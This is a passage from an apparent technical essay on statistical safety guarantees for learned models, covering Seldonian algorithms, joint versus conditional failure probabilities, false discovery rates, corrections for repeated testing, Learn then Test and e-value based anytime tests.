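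This algorithm can also return "no solution found", which it does if the search produces no acceptable policy or the computing budget runs out. Without a budget, the cycle of searching and testing might continue forever, because the underlying problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every case. A failed test leads to another search rather than directly to abstention. Each new round uses the same δ, so repeated attempts may affect the guarantee.

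*SMC-ES* also helps candidates pass, as the doubled margin does, by setting the guaranteed reward slightly below what the policy achieved in training, so that small variations don't cause a failure. The experiments set both the tolerated share of bad scenarios and δ at 1%. For a single policy, the exact binomial formula would then require 459 clean scenarios, and the paper reports using well over 1,000 in a row.

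Prinster and colleagues object that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained. The algorithm cannot adjust such a model, but its safety test can still accept or reject it. *SMC-ES* applied its test to 25 ready-made policies from a public collection, checking only whether they avoided unsafe states such as falling over. Six passed. All four policies for the humanoid, a simulated walking figure, failed.

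The humanoid policy that *SMC-ES* itself trained did pass, with a promised reward of 12,240. Even if the certificate is correct, the policy may fall or miss that reward in up to 1% of scenarios, so the certificate does not support the paper's claim that the policy guarantees the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state".

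## What the failure probability says about a model that was returned

A company that runs the four-step algorithm and receives a chatbot will want to know how likely that chatbot is to be unsafe. Frequentist statistics can't give a useful probability for one particular chatbot, but it can describe the share of returned models that are unsafe over many runs with fresh data. This share, called the conditional failure probability, can be far higher than δ, because δ limits unsafe models as a share of *all* runs, including those that end in an abstention.

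### From the joint to the conditional probability

Let R be the event that the algorithm returns its candidate, and U the event that the candidate is unsafe. (U stood for the upper bound before, but here it is an event.) In this notation, the earlier bound on the joint failure probability is

Pr(R and U) ≤ δ × Pr(U) ≤ δ.

Dividing by the return rate, Pr(R), gives the conditional failure probability:

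Pr(U given R) = Pr(R and U) / Pr(R) ≤ δ / Pr(R).

With δ = 0.05, if an algorithm returns a model in half of its runs, up to 10% of the returned models can be unsafe. At a return rate of 10%, up to half can be unsafe, and at 5%, all of them can be. These shares can exceed δ because each abstention counts as a run that met the constraint. Abstentions therefore keep the joint failure probability low without making the returned models any safer.

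The two probabilities are almost equal for an algorithm that rarely abstains. In one experiment by Chittepu and colleagues with δ = 0.1, all 30 candidates passed the safety test and none was unsafe, so both observed failure rates were zero.

### Three cases with the same δ

Suppose the company repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times at δ = 0.05, and unsafe candidates passed the test 5% of the time, the most that δ allows.

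If training works badly and 900 of the 1,000 candidates are unsafe, 45 of the unsafe candidates pass. With a power of 50%, 50 of the 100 safe candidates also pass, so 45 of the 95 chatbots the algorithm returns (47%) are unsafe. If training works well and only 100 candidates are unsafe, 5 of them pass. With a power of 90%, 810 of the 900 safe candidates also pass, so 5 of the 815 returned chatbots (0.6%) are unsafe. If all 1,000 candidates are unsafe, 50 pass, and every chatbot the algorithm returns is unsafe.

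| Candidates | Unsafe models returned | Safe models returned | Joint failure probability | Conditional failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% unsafe, power 50% | 45 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 4.5% | 47% |
| 10% unsafe, power 90% | 5 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| All unsafe | 50 of 1,000 | none exist | 5% | 100% |

The guarantee holds in all three cases, and the company receives the same certificate in each.

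When 90% of candidates are unsafe, the odds that a candidate is unsafe are 9 to 1. If the test has a power of 50%, a safe candidate is ten times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so after a pass the odds fall to 9 to 10. When 10% are unsafe and the power is 90%, the odds start at 1 to 9, a safe candidate is 18 times as likely to pass, and the odds fall to 1 to 162. The probability that a returned model is safe therefore depends on the quality of the candidates and the power of the test, and δ fixes neither. The program that rolls a twenty-sided die is equally likely to pass safe and unsafe candidates, so the ones it returns are, on average, no safer than the ones it started with.

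A low return rate is a warning sign, though it doesn't prove that the returned models are bad. If 10% of candidates are unsafe and the test has a power of only 10%, the algorithm returns 5 unsafe and 90 safe chatbots. The total of 95 is the same as in the top row of the table, but only 5% of these chatbots are unsafe, compared with 47% in that row. To tell the two cases apart, the company would need to know why its algorithm abstains so often.

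### The same distinction in medicine and manufacturing

Doctors face this problem when they interpret a positive test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a test detects half of the cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. It gives 50 correct positives and 45 false ones, so the probability that a person with a positive result has the disease, called the positive predictive value, is about 53%. The arithmetic is the same as in the top row of the table, where a safe candidate corresponds to a person with the disease and a pass corresponds to a positive result. A manufacturer can state the test's false-alarm rate, but the predictive value also depends on how common the disease is among the people who take the test.

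In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a sample from each delivered lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot. The consumer's risk is the probability that a lot of unacceptable quality passes inspection. It corresponds to Pr(R given U), the pass rate of unsafe candidates, and doesn't measure the share of accepted lots that are bad. If every lot from a supplier is equally bad, inspection reduces the number of lots the buyer accepts, but the accepted lots are no better than the rejected ones.

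*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), uses two probability distributions to calculate overall risks for buyers and producers. One describes the measuring system and the other the production process. A Seldonian algorithm has a counterpart only to the first, because its designer knows how the safety test behaves but the algorithm makes no assumption about how good the candidates are.

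### Why no test can bound the conditional probability

A designer might hope to bound the conditional failure probability directly with a stricter test. Suppose the designer promises that at most 20% of the models an algorithm returns will be unsafe, whatever the distribution of the data. An algorithm that keeps this promise can never return anything:

1. Take a population of prompts for which every candidate is unsafe. If the algorithm ever returns a model there, 100% of the models it returns are unsafe, which breaks the promise. In this population it must always abstain.
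2. It must therefore abstain on every data set that could occur in this population. If every chatbot has a harm rate of 1.3%, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to 2,000 test prompts is about 4 in a trillion. That is tiny, but it isn't zero, so the algorithm must abstain even on this perfect result. The same applies to every other pattern of harmful and harmless answers.
3. Now take a population for which every chatbot has a harm rate of 0.1%. The possible data sets are the same as before, and only their probabilities differ. The algorithm already has to abstain on all of them, so it abstains here too.

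The argument holds for any promised limit below 100% and any finite number of prompts. It does not apply to the joint guarantee, which tolerates some failures. Even if every candidate is unsafe, an algorithm with δ = 0.05 may return one in up to 5% of its runs. This allowance lets it return a model after seeing samples that unsafe candidates could produce but rarely do.

The argument requires a population in which every candidate is unsafe. No such population exists if the algorithm only ever returns the chatbot that refuses every prompt. Users can also rule such populations out by assuming, for example, that at least one candidate in ten is safe and that safe candidates pass at least half of the time. The conditional failure probability is then at most 47% at δ = 0.05, but this bound depends on an assumption that users cannot confirm from a single candidate's test results.

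Under the same assumption, the company could reduce the share of unsafe models among those returned to 5% by lowering δ to about 0.003, though it would need a larger test to keep the power at 50%. If every candidate is unsafe, any chatbot the algorithm returns will be unsafe, however small δ is. A δ of one in a million would only limit how often this happens, to at most about one chatbot in a million runs.

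### The false discovery rate

Statisticians faced the same problem when testing many hypotheses at once. A researcher who checks thousands of genes for a link to a disease, for example, tests a null hypothesis of "no link" for each gene and counts each rejection as a discovery. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of discoveries that are false. This share is undefined when the researcher rejects nothing, so Benjamini and Hochberg set it to zero in that case, because no false rejection can have occurred.

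This corresponds to the convention that NSF meets every constraint. Suppose there is a single candidate and the null hypothesis is that it is unsafe, so rejecting the hypothesis means returning the model. The share of false discoveries is then 1 if the algorithm returns an unsafe model and 0 otherwise, so its average over many runs, the false discovery rate, exactly equals the joint failure probability.

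Benjamini and Hochberg considered defining the false discovery rate only over cases with at least one rejection, but decided against it. If all the null hypotheses are true, every rejection is false, so this conditional rate equals 1 and no procedure can hold it below a chosen limit. This is the first step of the impossibility argument above.

Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, made the opposite choice and conditioned on at least one rejection. He argued that the rate should be 1 when every null hypothesis is true, and that nobody is interested in cases where no test is significant. He also warned against confusing the positive false discovery rate with the false discovery rate, a mistake he attributed to a 1998 study by Weller and colleagues. If a procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below 0.1 but makes a discovery only half the time, the positive false discovery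 rate can be as high as 0.2.

The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about which number to report. Storey accepts that a researcher who wants to fix an acceptable rate in advance has to use Benjamini and Hochberg's version. The positive rate is meant to be estimated afterwards, for a given rejection rule.

In large studies, the choice between the two rates often makes little difference. A researcher who tests thousands of genes will usually find something, so the probability of at least one discovery is close to 1, and Storey shows that the two rates converge under fairly general conditions as the number of tests grows. The researcher also has enough results to estimate the share of null hypotheses that are true. A Seldonian algorithm, however, tests one candidate and may abstain most of the time. The two rates can then differ greatly, and one test result is not enough to estimate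 the share of candidates that are unsafe.

### What a prior would add

A company could supply the missing share itself. Let π be its prior probability that a candidate is unsafe, q the probability that an unsafe candidate passes, and w the power. Bayes' theorem then gives

Pr(U given R) = πq / (πq + (1 − π)w).

Storey derives the same formula for the positive false discovery rate, and the three cases in the table follow from it. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) uses this kind of probability, called "Bayes FDR", for a decision-maker who approves a proposal whenever a test result falls below a cutoff. The company could use this probability directly to judge how far to trust a chatbot that passed.

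Suppose the company audited 200 earlier candidates and found 40 of them unsafe. Using π = 0.2 for the next candidate assumes that it comes from the same source as those 200. A new training method, a larger model or a different group of users could make that assumption false, and these are the situations in which a company most needs a safety test.

A single value of π isn't enough either, because q depends on *how* unsafe the unsafe candidates are. For example, a chatbot passes the exact binomial test with 2,000 prompts if it gives 12 or fewer harmful answers. Suppose 10% of candidates have a harm rate of 0.5%, which gives each of them a 79% chance of passing. If the other 90% have a harm rate of 1.3%, about 2% of the returned chatbots are unsafe. If the other 90% are only just above the limit of 1%, about 30% of the returned chatbots are unsafe. The company therefore needs a prior over the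 whole range of harm rates. A high conditional failure probability also doesn't necessarily mean a lot of harm, since all the unsafe chatbots in the second case barely miss the limit.

With a full prior, the company could also use the exact number of harmful answers, rather than only the fact that the chatbot passed. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* distinguishes the Bayes FDR from the local false discovery rate, which is the probability of the null hypothesis given the exact result. Suppose again that 90% of candidates have a harm rate of 1.3% and 10% have a rate of 0.5%. A chatbot that just passes, with 12 harmful answers, has about an 8% probability of being unsafe, while one that passes with 4 has a probability of about 0.004%. Readers can't see this difference if the safety test reports only "returned" or "NSF", so the count is worth publishing along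 with the certificate.

### What the joint guarantee is good for

Controlling δ still makes sense, because the designer has to prove the guarantee before anyone has collected data, when nobody knows how good the candidates will be. A joint guarantee is possible at that stage, but the impossibility argument shows that a conditional one would require an algorithm that never returns a model.

The joint probability is also the relevant one for anyone responsible for all the runs together, such as a regulator who wants few unsafe chatbots on the market. In the three cases, a company that released every candidate without a test would release 900, 100 and 1,000 unsafe chatbots per 1,000 runs. With the test, it would release 45, 5 and 50. The test blocks at least 95% of the unsafe candidates in every case, however bad the training is. A hospital that buys one of the 95 chatbots in the top row of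 the table is in a different position, because the 905 abstentions don't make its own chatbot any safer.

Thomas and colleagues simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes, using algorithms that learned from past records to improve a patient's rule for how much insulin to inject before meals. A standard algorithm often proposed rules that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm, which applies the test, never proposed such a rule in 200 trials.

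If there were no failures in 200 independent trials, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the joint failure probability is below about 1.5%. The evidence on the conditional probability would be weaker, because only the trials that produced a new rule count towards it. If there were just 20 of those, we could conclude only that the conditional failure probability is below 13.9%, at the same confidence level.

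The strongest point in favor of δ is that large violations rarely pass. At δ = 0.05, a candidate whose true harm rate is exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, and candidates over the limit pass less often. If the estimated harm rate is normally distributed around the true one, a candidate passes when its estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors below the limit, where the standard error measures how far estimates typically fall from the true rate. A candidate one standard error over the limit therefore needs an estimate at least 2.645 standard errors below its true rate, which happens about 0.4% of the time. A candidate two standard errors over passes about 0.01% of the time. With a 1% limit and 2,000 test prompts, the standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, so these two candidates have true harm rates of about 1.22% and 1.44%.

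This also limits the average harm from failures. A run's excess harm is the amount by which the returned chatbot's harm rate exceeds 1%, or zero if the chatbot is safe or the algorithm abstains. Candidates far over the limit almost never pass, and those that pass more often are only slightly over. The average excess across runs is highest when every candidate is about 0.4 standard errors over the limit, and even then it is only 0.008 standard errors. With 2,000 prompts, that is about 18 harmful answers per million, on top of the 10,000 per million that the limit permits.

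Like δ, this is an average over all runs, so it doesn't protect the user of one returned chatbot. If every candidate were two standard errors over the limit, the algorithm would return a model about once in 7,500 runs, and that model's harm rate would be 1.44%. The defense also assumes that the company accepts the algorithm's abstentions. If the company keeps collecting fresh data and rerunning the algorithm until it returns a model, the conditional failure probability applies instead.

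### Guarantees within each group of cases

Some recent work seeks guarantees that hold under more specific conditions. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (Baghi, 2026) presents RouteCert, a method for systems that start with partial information about a case and can obtain more at a cost. For example, a system that detects heart attacks might start with one lead of an electrocardiogram, which is one electrical view of the heart, and request more leads if it is unsure. It then answers or declines the case. RouteCert groups cases by the inputs the system had when it stopped, and aims to keep the error rate among the answered cases in each group at or below a cap α.

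The method splits each group's calibration cases in half. It uses one half to choose a confidence cutoff above which the system will answer, and the other half to test that single cutoff with an exact binomial bound. If the bound is above α, the system declines every case in the group. The cutoff plays the role of the candidate, and the guarantee has the usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ, a group either gets no cutoff or gets one whose error rate is at most α.

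RouteCert therefore conditions on the inputs that the system ended up with and on the system having answered. It does not condition on the cutoff having passed its test, so δ still bounds the joint probability that a cutoff passes and has an error rate above α. If every possible cutoff for a group had an error rate above α, any cutoff that passed would be bad. The error rate within a group is a reasonable target because a calibration sample can contain many answered cases with the same inputs, but it contains only one instance of a cutoff passing or failing.

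Conditioning on the inputs is difficult because the system determines which inputs a case has. Baghi gives an example in which this ruins the guarantee completely. Each case has a score, and a prediction covers the case if the score is at or below a threshold. Calibration sets the threshold so that about 90% of scores fall below it. For any grouping fixed in advance, about 90% of the cases in each group are covered. But if the system sends a case to a special group exactly when its score is above the threshold, none of the cases in that group are covered.

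Baghi offers two remedies. The system can decide when to stop without using any number from the calibration data. Or the designer can fix a list of complete policies in advance and test every policy on every group, correcting for the number of tests. The calibration data can then also guide the choice among the policies.

The correction is necessary because the system goes into use even if only some groups pass. With eight groups and δ = 0.1 for each, the probability that at least one has a bad cutoff could be as high as 80%. A Seldonian algorithm with several constraints avoids this problem because its candidate must pass all the tests.

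A guarantee that holds for all groups at once requires more data. With α and δ both at 0.1, a single group needs at least 22 answered cases without an error. If the guarantee must hold for eight groups at once, each group needs at least 42. On MHEALTH, a set of recordings from wearable sensors, the share of cases the system answered fell from 36% to about 1% when Baghi required the guarantee to hold for all groups at once.

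A single cutoff for all cases needs less data, but it can hide a high error rate in one group. On a benchmark with text, audio and video inputs, a single cutoff led to an error rate of 14.5% in the worst group, against a cap of 10%. With separate cutoffs, the worst group's rate was 3.4%, and the system answered about as many cases as before. An error here means disagreeing with a reference model that sees all the inputs, and that model was itself right only about half the time. When Baghi required correct answers instead, no cutoff passed, so the system answered nothing.

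In the electrocardiogram experiment, the system answered 71% of cases from 1,904 patients it had not seen before. It disagreed with the cardiologist's diagnosis on 7.4% of the cases it answered, within the 10% cap. Among patients who had had a heart attack, however, it answered only 53.5% of cases and got about a third of those wrong. For the other patients, 98.5% of its answers were correct. Baghi notes that the guarantee is conditional on the inputs, not on the disease. A hospital that wanted to limit missed heart attacks could make the error rate among heart-attack patients a separate constraint and test it on those patients alone.

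## Trying again after an abstention, and testing several candidates

A company whose algorithm returns NSF will probably train another chatbot and test that. But δ bounds the failure probability of a single run, not of a series of runs that ends when a chatbot passes.

Suppose every chatbot the company can train is barely unsafe, so each one passes the safety test with probability 0.05 on fresh test data. The probability of at least one false pass in k tries is

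1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 40% for 10 tries and 64% for 20. If the company never gives up, it will eventually certify an unsafe chatbot, on average at the twentieth try. Worse chatbots take longer to slip through. With a harm rate of 1.3% and 2,000 test prompts, the chance of a false pass in 20 tries is below 4%.

If some candidates are safe, the series may end with either a safe or an unsafe one. The chance that the final candidate is unsafe is the conditional failure probability, which was 47% in the earlier case where 90% of candidates were unsafe and the power was 50%.

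The robot-policy method *SMC-ES* has this weakness because it tests a new policy in every round at the same δ of 1%. If all its policies were barely unsafe, the chance of a false pass could reach 9.6% over ten rounds.

### Reusing the test data

Fresh test prompts cost money, so the company may want to reuse the old ones. This is acceptable if the test results don't influence which chatbots it tests. If it chooses ten chatbots in advance and runs them all on the same 2,000 prompts, each test is valid on its own, and the probability that at least one unsafe chatbot passes is at most 10δ.

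Even that bound no longer holds once the company uses the results of a failed test to change the chatbot. Suppose the first chatbot has a harm rate of 1.3% and gives 26 harmful answers. The developers read them, train the chatbot to refuse those 26 prompts, and repeat the test on the same prompts. The chatbot now gives no harmful answers, and the exact binomial bound on its harm rate is 0.15%, but its harm rate on new prompts may still be close to 1.3%. Developers make the same mistake less obviously when they keep whichever training changes reduce the number of harmful answers on the test prompts.

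Extending a failed test also gives the chatbot a second chance to pass. If the company plans to require 299 prompts with no harmful answers but extends the test to 473 prompts after seeing one, a chatbot just above the 1% limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The chance of an error grows with the number of looks at the data. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally good models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced an error in 30% to 51% of runs. With a single planned look, the rate was below 4%.

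Thomas and colleagues had to deal with repeated tests in their 2015 work on policy improvement. Their algorithm, Daedalus, collects data in batches and tests one candidate policy after each batch. It adds a fifth of each batch to the training set and the rest to the test set. If a candidate passes and looks better than every policy accepted so far, Daedalus adopts it and discards the test data.

Daedalus's guarantee applies to each batch separately. For k batches together, the paper gives a bound of min{1, 2δ}, which is correct for two batches but not for more. The general bound is min{1, kδ}, so the 2 is probably a misprint. At δ = 0.05, the general bound reaches 1 after 20 batches and no longer guarantees anything.

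In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues used a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps the old test data. Those data influence which policy collects the next batch, and that batch influences the next candidate, so later tests are no longer strictly valid. They considered this influence small and thought the growing test set was worth it. At δ = 0.05, they found no errors in two of the three test problems and an error rate below 0.6% in the third. The 0.6% probably refers to individual tests, since one bad run in 100 trials would already be 1%. If so, it doesn't show how often a whole series of batches included a bad policy.

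### Why the abstentions must be on record

A chatbot that passes at the first try deserves more trust than one that passes after 19 abstentions, even if their test results are identical. Suppose a regulator knows that a developer uses one of two training methods. One always produces safe chatbots, which pass half the time, and the other always produces barely unsafe chatbots, which pass 5% of the time. A pass at the first try is ten times as likely with the safe method, but a pass after exactly 19 abstentions is about 20,000 times as likely with the unsafe one.

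The regulator can draw this conclusion only if the developer has recorded the abstentions. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) includes such a record in its procedure for replacing a model with a newer version. When a test fails, the attempt ends and the developer records the failure, the sample sizes and the test used. Repairing the model starts a new attempt, which requires either new data or a plan for repeated testing made in advance.

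### Dividing δ among the tries

The simplest such plan fixes the number of tries, K, and tests each candidate at δ/K. Each unsafe candidate then passes with probability at most δ/K. The probability that at least one passes is no larger than the sum of these probabilities, so it is at most K × δ/K = δ. This is the Bonferroni correction. The bound holds even if the tests share data, as long as no test result influences a later candidate.

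If the company doesn't know how many tries it will need, it can spend δ over an open-ended sequence. At try k it uses

δₖ = 6δ / (π²k²).

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so all the δₖ together add up to δ, however long the company continues. For a limit of 1% and δ = 0.05, the two plans require these numbers of prompts without a harmful answer:

| Try | δ/20 at each of 20 tries | 6δ/(π²k²) |
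|---|---|---|
| 1 | 597 | 348 |
| 2 | 597 | 486 |
| 5 | 597 | 668 |
| 10 | 597 | 806 |
| 20 | 597 | 944 |

A single uncorrected test takes 299 samples. The open-ended plan needs fewer samples for the first three tries and more after that. Other sequences divide δ differently. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses δ/(2.11 × (k+1) × ln²(k+1)). This gives the first try 49% of δ, compared with 61% under the formula above, but leaves more for the fifth try and all later ones.

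The correction also makes a test of fixed size harder to pass. With 2,000 prompts, dividing δ by 20 lowers the number of harmful answers allowed from 12 to 8. A chatbot with a harm rate of 0.5% then passes about 33% of the time instead of 79%.

Testing several candidates without correcting for their number can greatly increase the chance of releasing a harmful model. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful. When they released any candidate that passed at the 5% level, a harmful model got through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

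The correction only helps if the test requires evidence of safety. Some rules release a model unless the data show that it is harmful, and under those rules a stricter standard of proof makes release easier. Zhang and colleagues simulated an upgrade that was slightly too harmful on one of 32 groups of tasks. A rule that blocked release only on proof of harm, with its error rate divided by 32, released the upgrade in 99.7% of trials. A test that required proof of acceptable performance on every group released it in 2.6%.

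Small losses can also add up over a series of successful upgrades, and no division of δ prevents this. Zhang and colleagues count an upgrade as safe if it is worse than the current model by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, ten safe upgrades could lose 20 points in total. They suggest comparing every upgrade with one fixed reference model or limiting the total loss.

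### Testing in a fixed order

Sometimes a developer can test several candidates, each at the full δ. Suppose the company has one chatbot with ten settings of a safety filter, from strictest to loosest. It tests the settings in that order and stops at the first failure. It may then use any setting that passed.

This needs no correction because the company can't certify any unsafe setting unless the first unsafe one in the order passes, and that one passes with probability at most δ. The settings before it are safe, so passing them is no error.

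The company must choose the order without looking at the test data, and a poor order can leave good candidates untested. If the third setting fails, for example, the company never tests the other seven. The method also doesn't help a company whose first candidate has failed, because it allows another test only after a pass. If even the strictest setting fails, the result is an abstention.

### Learn then Test

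*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned these corrections into a general method for adjusting a model after training. The user lists the model's possible settings, such as the ten filter settings, and chooses a limit on the risk. For each setting λ, the null hypothesis is that the risk at λ exceeds the limit. The method calculates a p-value for each hypothesis from held-out data, then applies a correction, such as Bonferroni or the fixed order, that keeps the probability of any false rejection at or below δ. The settings whose hypotheses it rejects form the accepted set.

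With probability at least 1 − δ, *every* setting in the accepted set is safe, so the user can pick the most helpful one, even by looking at the same data again. A Seldonian algorithm with a single candidate has to choose that candidate beforehand, on separate data. This leaves less data for the safety test but avoids dividing δ. Learn then Test with Bonferroni uses all the data for its tests and divides δ among the settings.

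If no setting passes, the accepted set is empty and the method abstains. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the highest risk in an empty set as −∞, which is below any limit. Abstaining therefore counts as meeting the limit, as it does under the convention that g(NSF) ≤ 0, and the guarantee is again joint.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026), a monograph on Learn then Test and its successors, includes an experiment that shows how much abstentions can contribute. The task was to choose among 12 configurations of a classifier for clothing images, with a limit of 20% on the error rate and δ = 0.2. Choosing the configuration with the lowest observed error broke the limit in 53 of 100 random splits of the data, while Learn then Test broke it in 3.

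Farzaneh and Simeone attribute the difference to selection bias, since the configuration that looks best may have been lucky. But their version of Learn then Test also picks the configuration with the lowest observed error among those that pass. That configuration has the smallest p-value of all the candidates, so it passes if any of them do. Learn then Test therefore returns the same configuration as the ordinary method whenever it returns one, and the improvement must come from abstaining on about half of the splits. The 3% then amounts to at least 6% of the configurations it returned.

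### Successors for language models

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Learn then Test with a newer method on language models that answer a question only if a score clears a threshold. The method itself abstains only if it accepts no threshold. The Learn then Test version tests 20 thresholds, each at δ/20 with the exact binomial bound, and uses the passing threshold at which the model answers the most questions.

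Learn then Test answered 99.91% of the multiple-choice questions in CommonsenseQA with an error rate of 15.98%, using the model Qwen2.5-32B and a limit of 20% errors among answered questions. The paper's own method answered 77.52% with an error rate of 7.76%. There was little reason to decline questions, since the model's error rate was already below the limit when it answered almost all of them. Across 60 combinations of dataset, model and limit, Learn then Test answered more questions than the paper's method in 51 and fewer in 6. However, the guarantees differ, because Learn then Test certifies the particular threshold in use, with probability 1 − δ, while the paper's method controls an average over calibration samples.

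Other successors relax the guarantee so that they can accept more settings. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an experiment in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct classified film reviews as positive or negative. They wanted the shortest of 100 prompt templates that reliably kept errors to at most 20%, because longer prompts cost more. A method that used prior beliefs about which templates were more reliable found shorter ones than plain Learn then Test did.

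In that experiment, all the methods controlled the false discovery rate at 10%, which limits the average share of unreliable templates in the accepted set. This is not enough for a user who deploys only the shortest accepted template. If the accepted set always held 20 templates and the two shortest were unreliable, the rate would be exactly 10%, but the deployed template would always be unreliable. This is a real risk here because the method assumes that shorter templates tend to be less reliable.

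In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) keep the stricter guarantee when choosing among several trained policies. Their agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never coordinated with, as a warehouse robot might when working among robots that run other companies' software. The developer supplies ℓ candidate policies and records of past episodes. The algorithm tests every candidate at δ/ℓ, estimates the reward of those that pass, and returns the one with the highest estimate. If none passes, it returns "NO SOLUTION".

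In one test problem, three agents had to choose matching actions to move along a chain of states. The δ of 0.15 was split equally among four candidate policies, so each test used 0.0375. A baseline that picked the candidate with the highest estimated reward chose an unreliable policy in 10% to 25% of runs, while the Seldonian version never chose one. With only 20 recorded episodes and bounds based on Student's t, the Seldonian version still returned a policy about a quarter of the time.

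In a modified game of blackjack, with δ = 0.05, the algorithm needed at least 5,000 episodes before it returned policies regularly. With very small data sets, the version based on Student's t occasionally returned a bad policy. Dividing δ by ℓ corrects for the number of candidates, but it doesn't fix a bound that is invalid for small samples.

### Tests that can stop at any time

A company may also want to check results as they come in and stop once they are clear. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, but *e-values* do. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the model is unsafe. By Markov's inequality, an unsafe model's e-value reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the company can therefore certify the model when the e-value is at least 20.

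One way to build an e-value is to bet against the hypothesis that the chatbot is unsafe. The company starts with an imaginary $1. Before each test prompt it stakes half of its money on a harmless answer, at odds that would be fair if the harm rate were exactly 1%. A harmless answer multiplies its money by 1.00505, and a harmful one halves it. At a harm rate of 1% the average multiplier is

0.99 × 1.00505 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1,

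and at higher rates it is below 1. If the chatbot is unsafe, the company can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that its money *ever* reaches $20 is then at most 5%. It may check after every prompt, stop whenever it likes, or add more prompts after a disappointing start.

With no harmful answers, the money reaches $20 after 595 prompts. Each harmful answer cancels the gains from about 138 harmless ones. A chatbot with a harm rate of 0.5% would need about 1,900 prompts on average. If the company staked everything each time, it would need only 299 clean prompts, the same number as the fixed test, but a single harmful answer would leave it with nothing.

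The same idea gives confidence bounds that hold at all times. The company plays a separate game against every possible harm rate and rules out the rates against which its money has reached $20. The upper bound is the highest rate it has not ruled out. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed bounds of this kind in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2024). In the leaderboard simulation with 200 looks, the anytime-valid test erred in only 1.6% of runs.

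Farzaneh and Simeone describe an adaptive version of Learn then Test that uses such bets. It keeps a separate account for each setting, spends more test data on the settings that look promising, and stops when it has certified enough of them. The correction for testing several settings still applies, so with 20 settings and δ = 0.05, an account has to reach $400.

A test that can be stopped at any time is still not valid if the model changes partway through. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated for one model certifies nothing about its replacement. A company that retrains its chatbot must therefore open a new betting account with $1 and give it a share of δ. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) addresses language models that keep changing through reinforcement learning. It runs one betting process for each threshold on a grid, divides δ among them, and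 requires each bet to depend only on what was known before the answer being bet on.

### Many developers

Even if every developer runs its algorithm only once, there are many attempts across the market. With N developers, each using the same δ, the expected number of false passes is at most Nδ. For 1,000 developers and δ = 0.05, this bound is 50. If each developer makes ten tries on fresh data without correcting for the repeated attempts, the bound rises to 500.

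Outsiders see only the models that passed. If 800 of the 1,000 developers release a certified chatbot, 50 false passes would be about 6% of those on the market, but if only 95 do, 50 would be more than half. A buyer who sees 95 certified chatbots can't tell whether they came from 100 attempts, with up to 5 expected false passes, or from 1,000, with up to 50. A public register of attempts, including abstentions, would show buyers how many there were.

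The average number of failures is at most Nδ even if the runs are not independent, but the failures may then occur together. Suppose all 1,000 developers build on the same barely unsafe model and test it on the same 2,000 prompts. In 95% of cases none of them passes, and in the other 5% they all pass and the market has 1,000 unsafe chatbots, so the average is still 50.

A regulator who wants at most a 5% chance of *any* false pass among 1,000 developers could require each to test once at δ = 0.00005. For a 1% limit on the rate of harmful answers, each developer would then need 986 prompts without a harmful answer instead of 299. The regulator would still have to know how many times each developer had tried.

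## What is used when no model is returned

A developer who stops trying after an abstention still has to run something, usually the system already in use, which Thomas and colleagues call the baseline solution in their 2017 preprint. The convention sets g(NSF) to zero or less regardless of whether the baseline is safe, so an abstention can count as a success under the guarantee and still leave people with an unsafe system.

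### Three patients

Insulin dosing shows the difference. Let c(θ) be the share of days with hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood sugar) under a dosing rule θ, and let θ₀ be the patient's current rule. In their diabetes simulations, Thomas and colleagues used a relative constraint, which in this notation is

g(θ) = c(θ) − c(θ₀).

A new rule is safe if it causes no more hypoglycemia than the current one. A doctor might prefer an absolute limit, such as hypoglycemia on at most 5% of days, which gives g(θ) = c(θ) − 0.05.

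Suppose the algorithm returns NSF for three patients, and each continues with the current rule if there is one. The convention g(NSF) = 0 applies to all of them, but the true values differ:

| Current rule | True g, relative constraint | True g, absolute limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hypoglycemia on 3% of days | 0 | −0.02 |
| Hypoglycemia on 9% of days | 0 | +0.04 |
| None (newly diagnosed) | Undefined | Depends on the dose someone chooses |

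If the current rule is known to meet the limit, the convention is harmless. Engineers sometimes build such a baseline on purpose. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller runs a machine until the machine comes too close to a safety boundary, and a fallback controller then takes over. Engineers design the fallback from a mathematical model of the machine, so its safety depends on that model being right.

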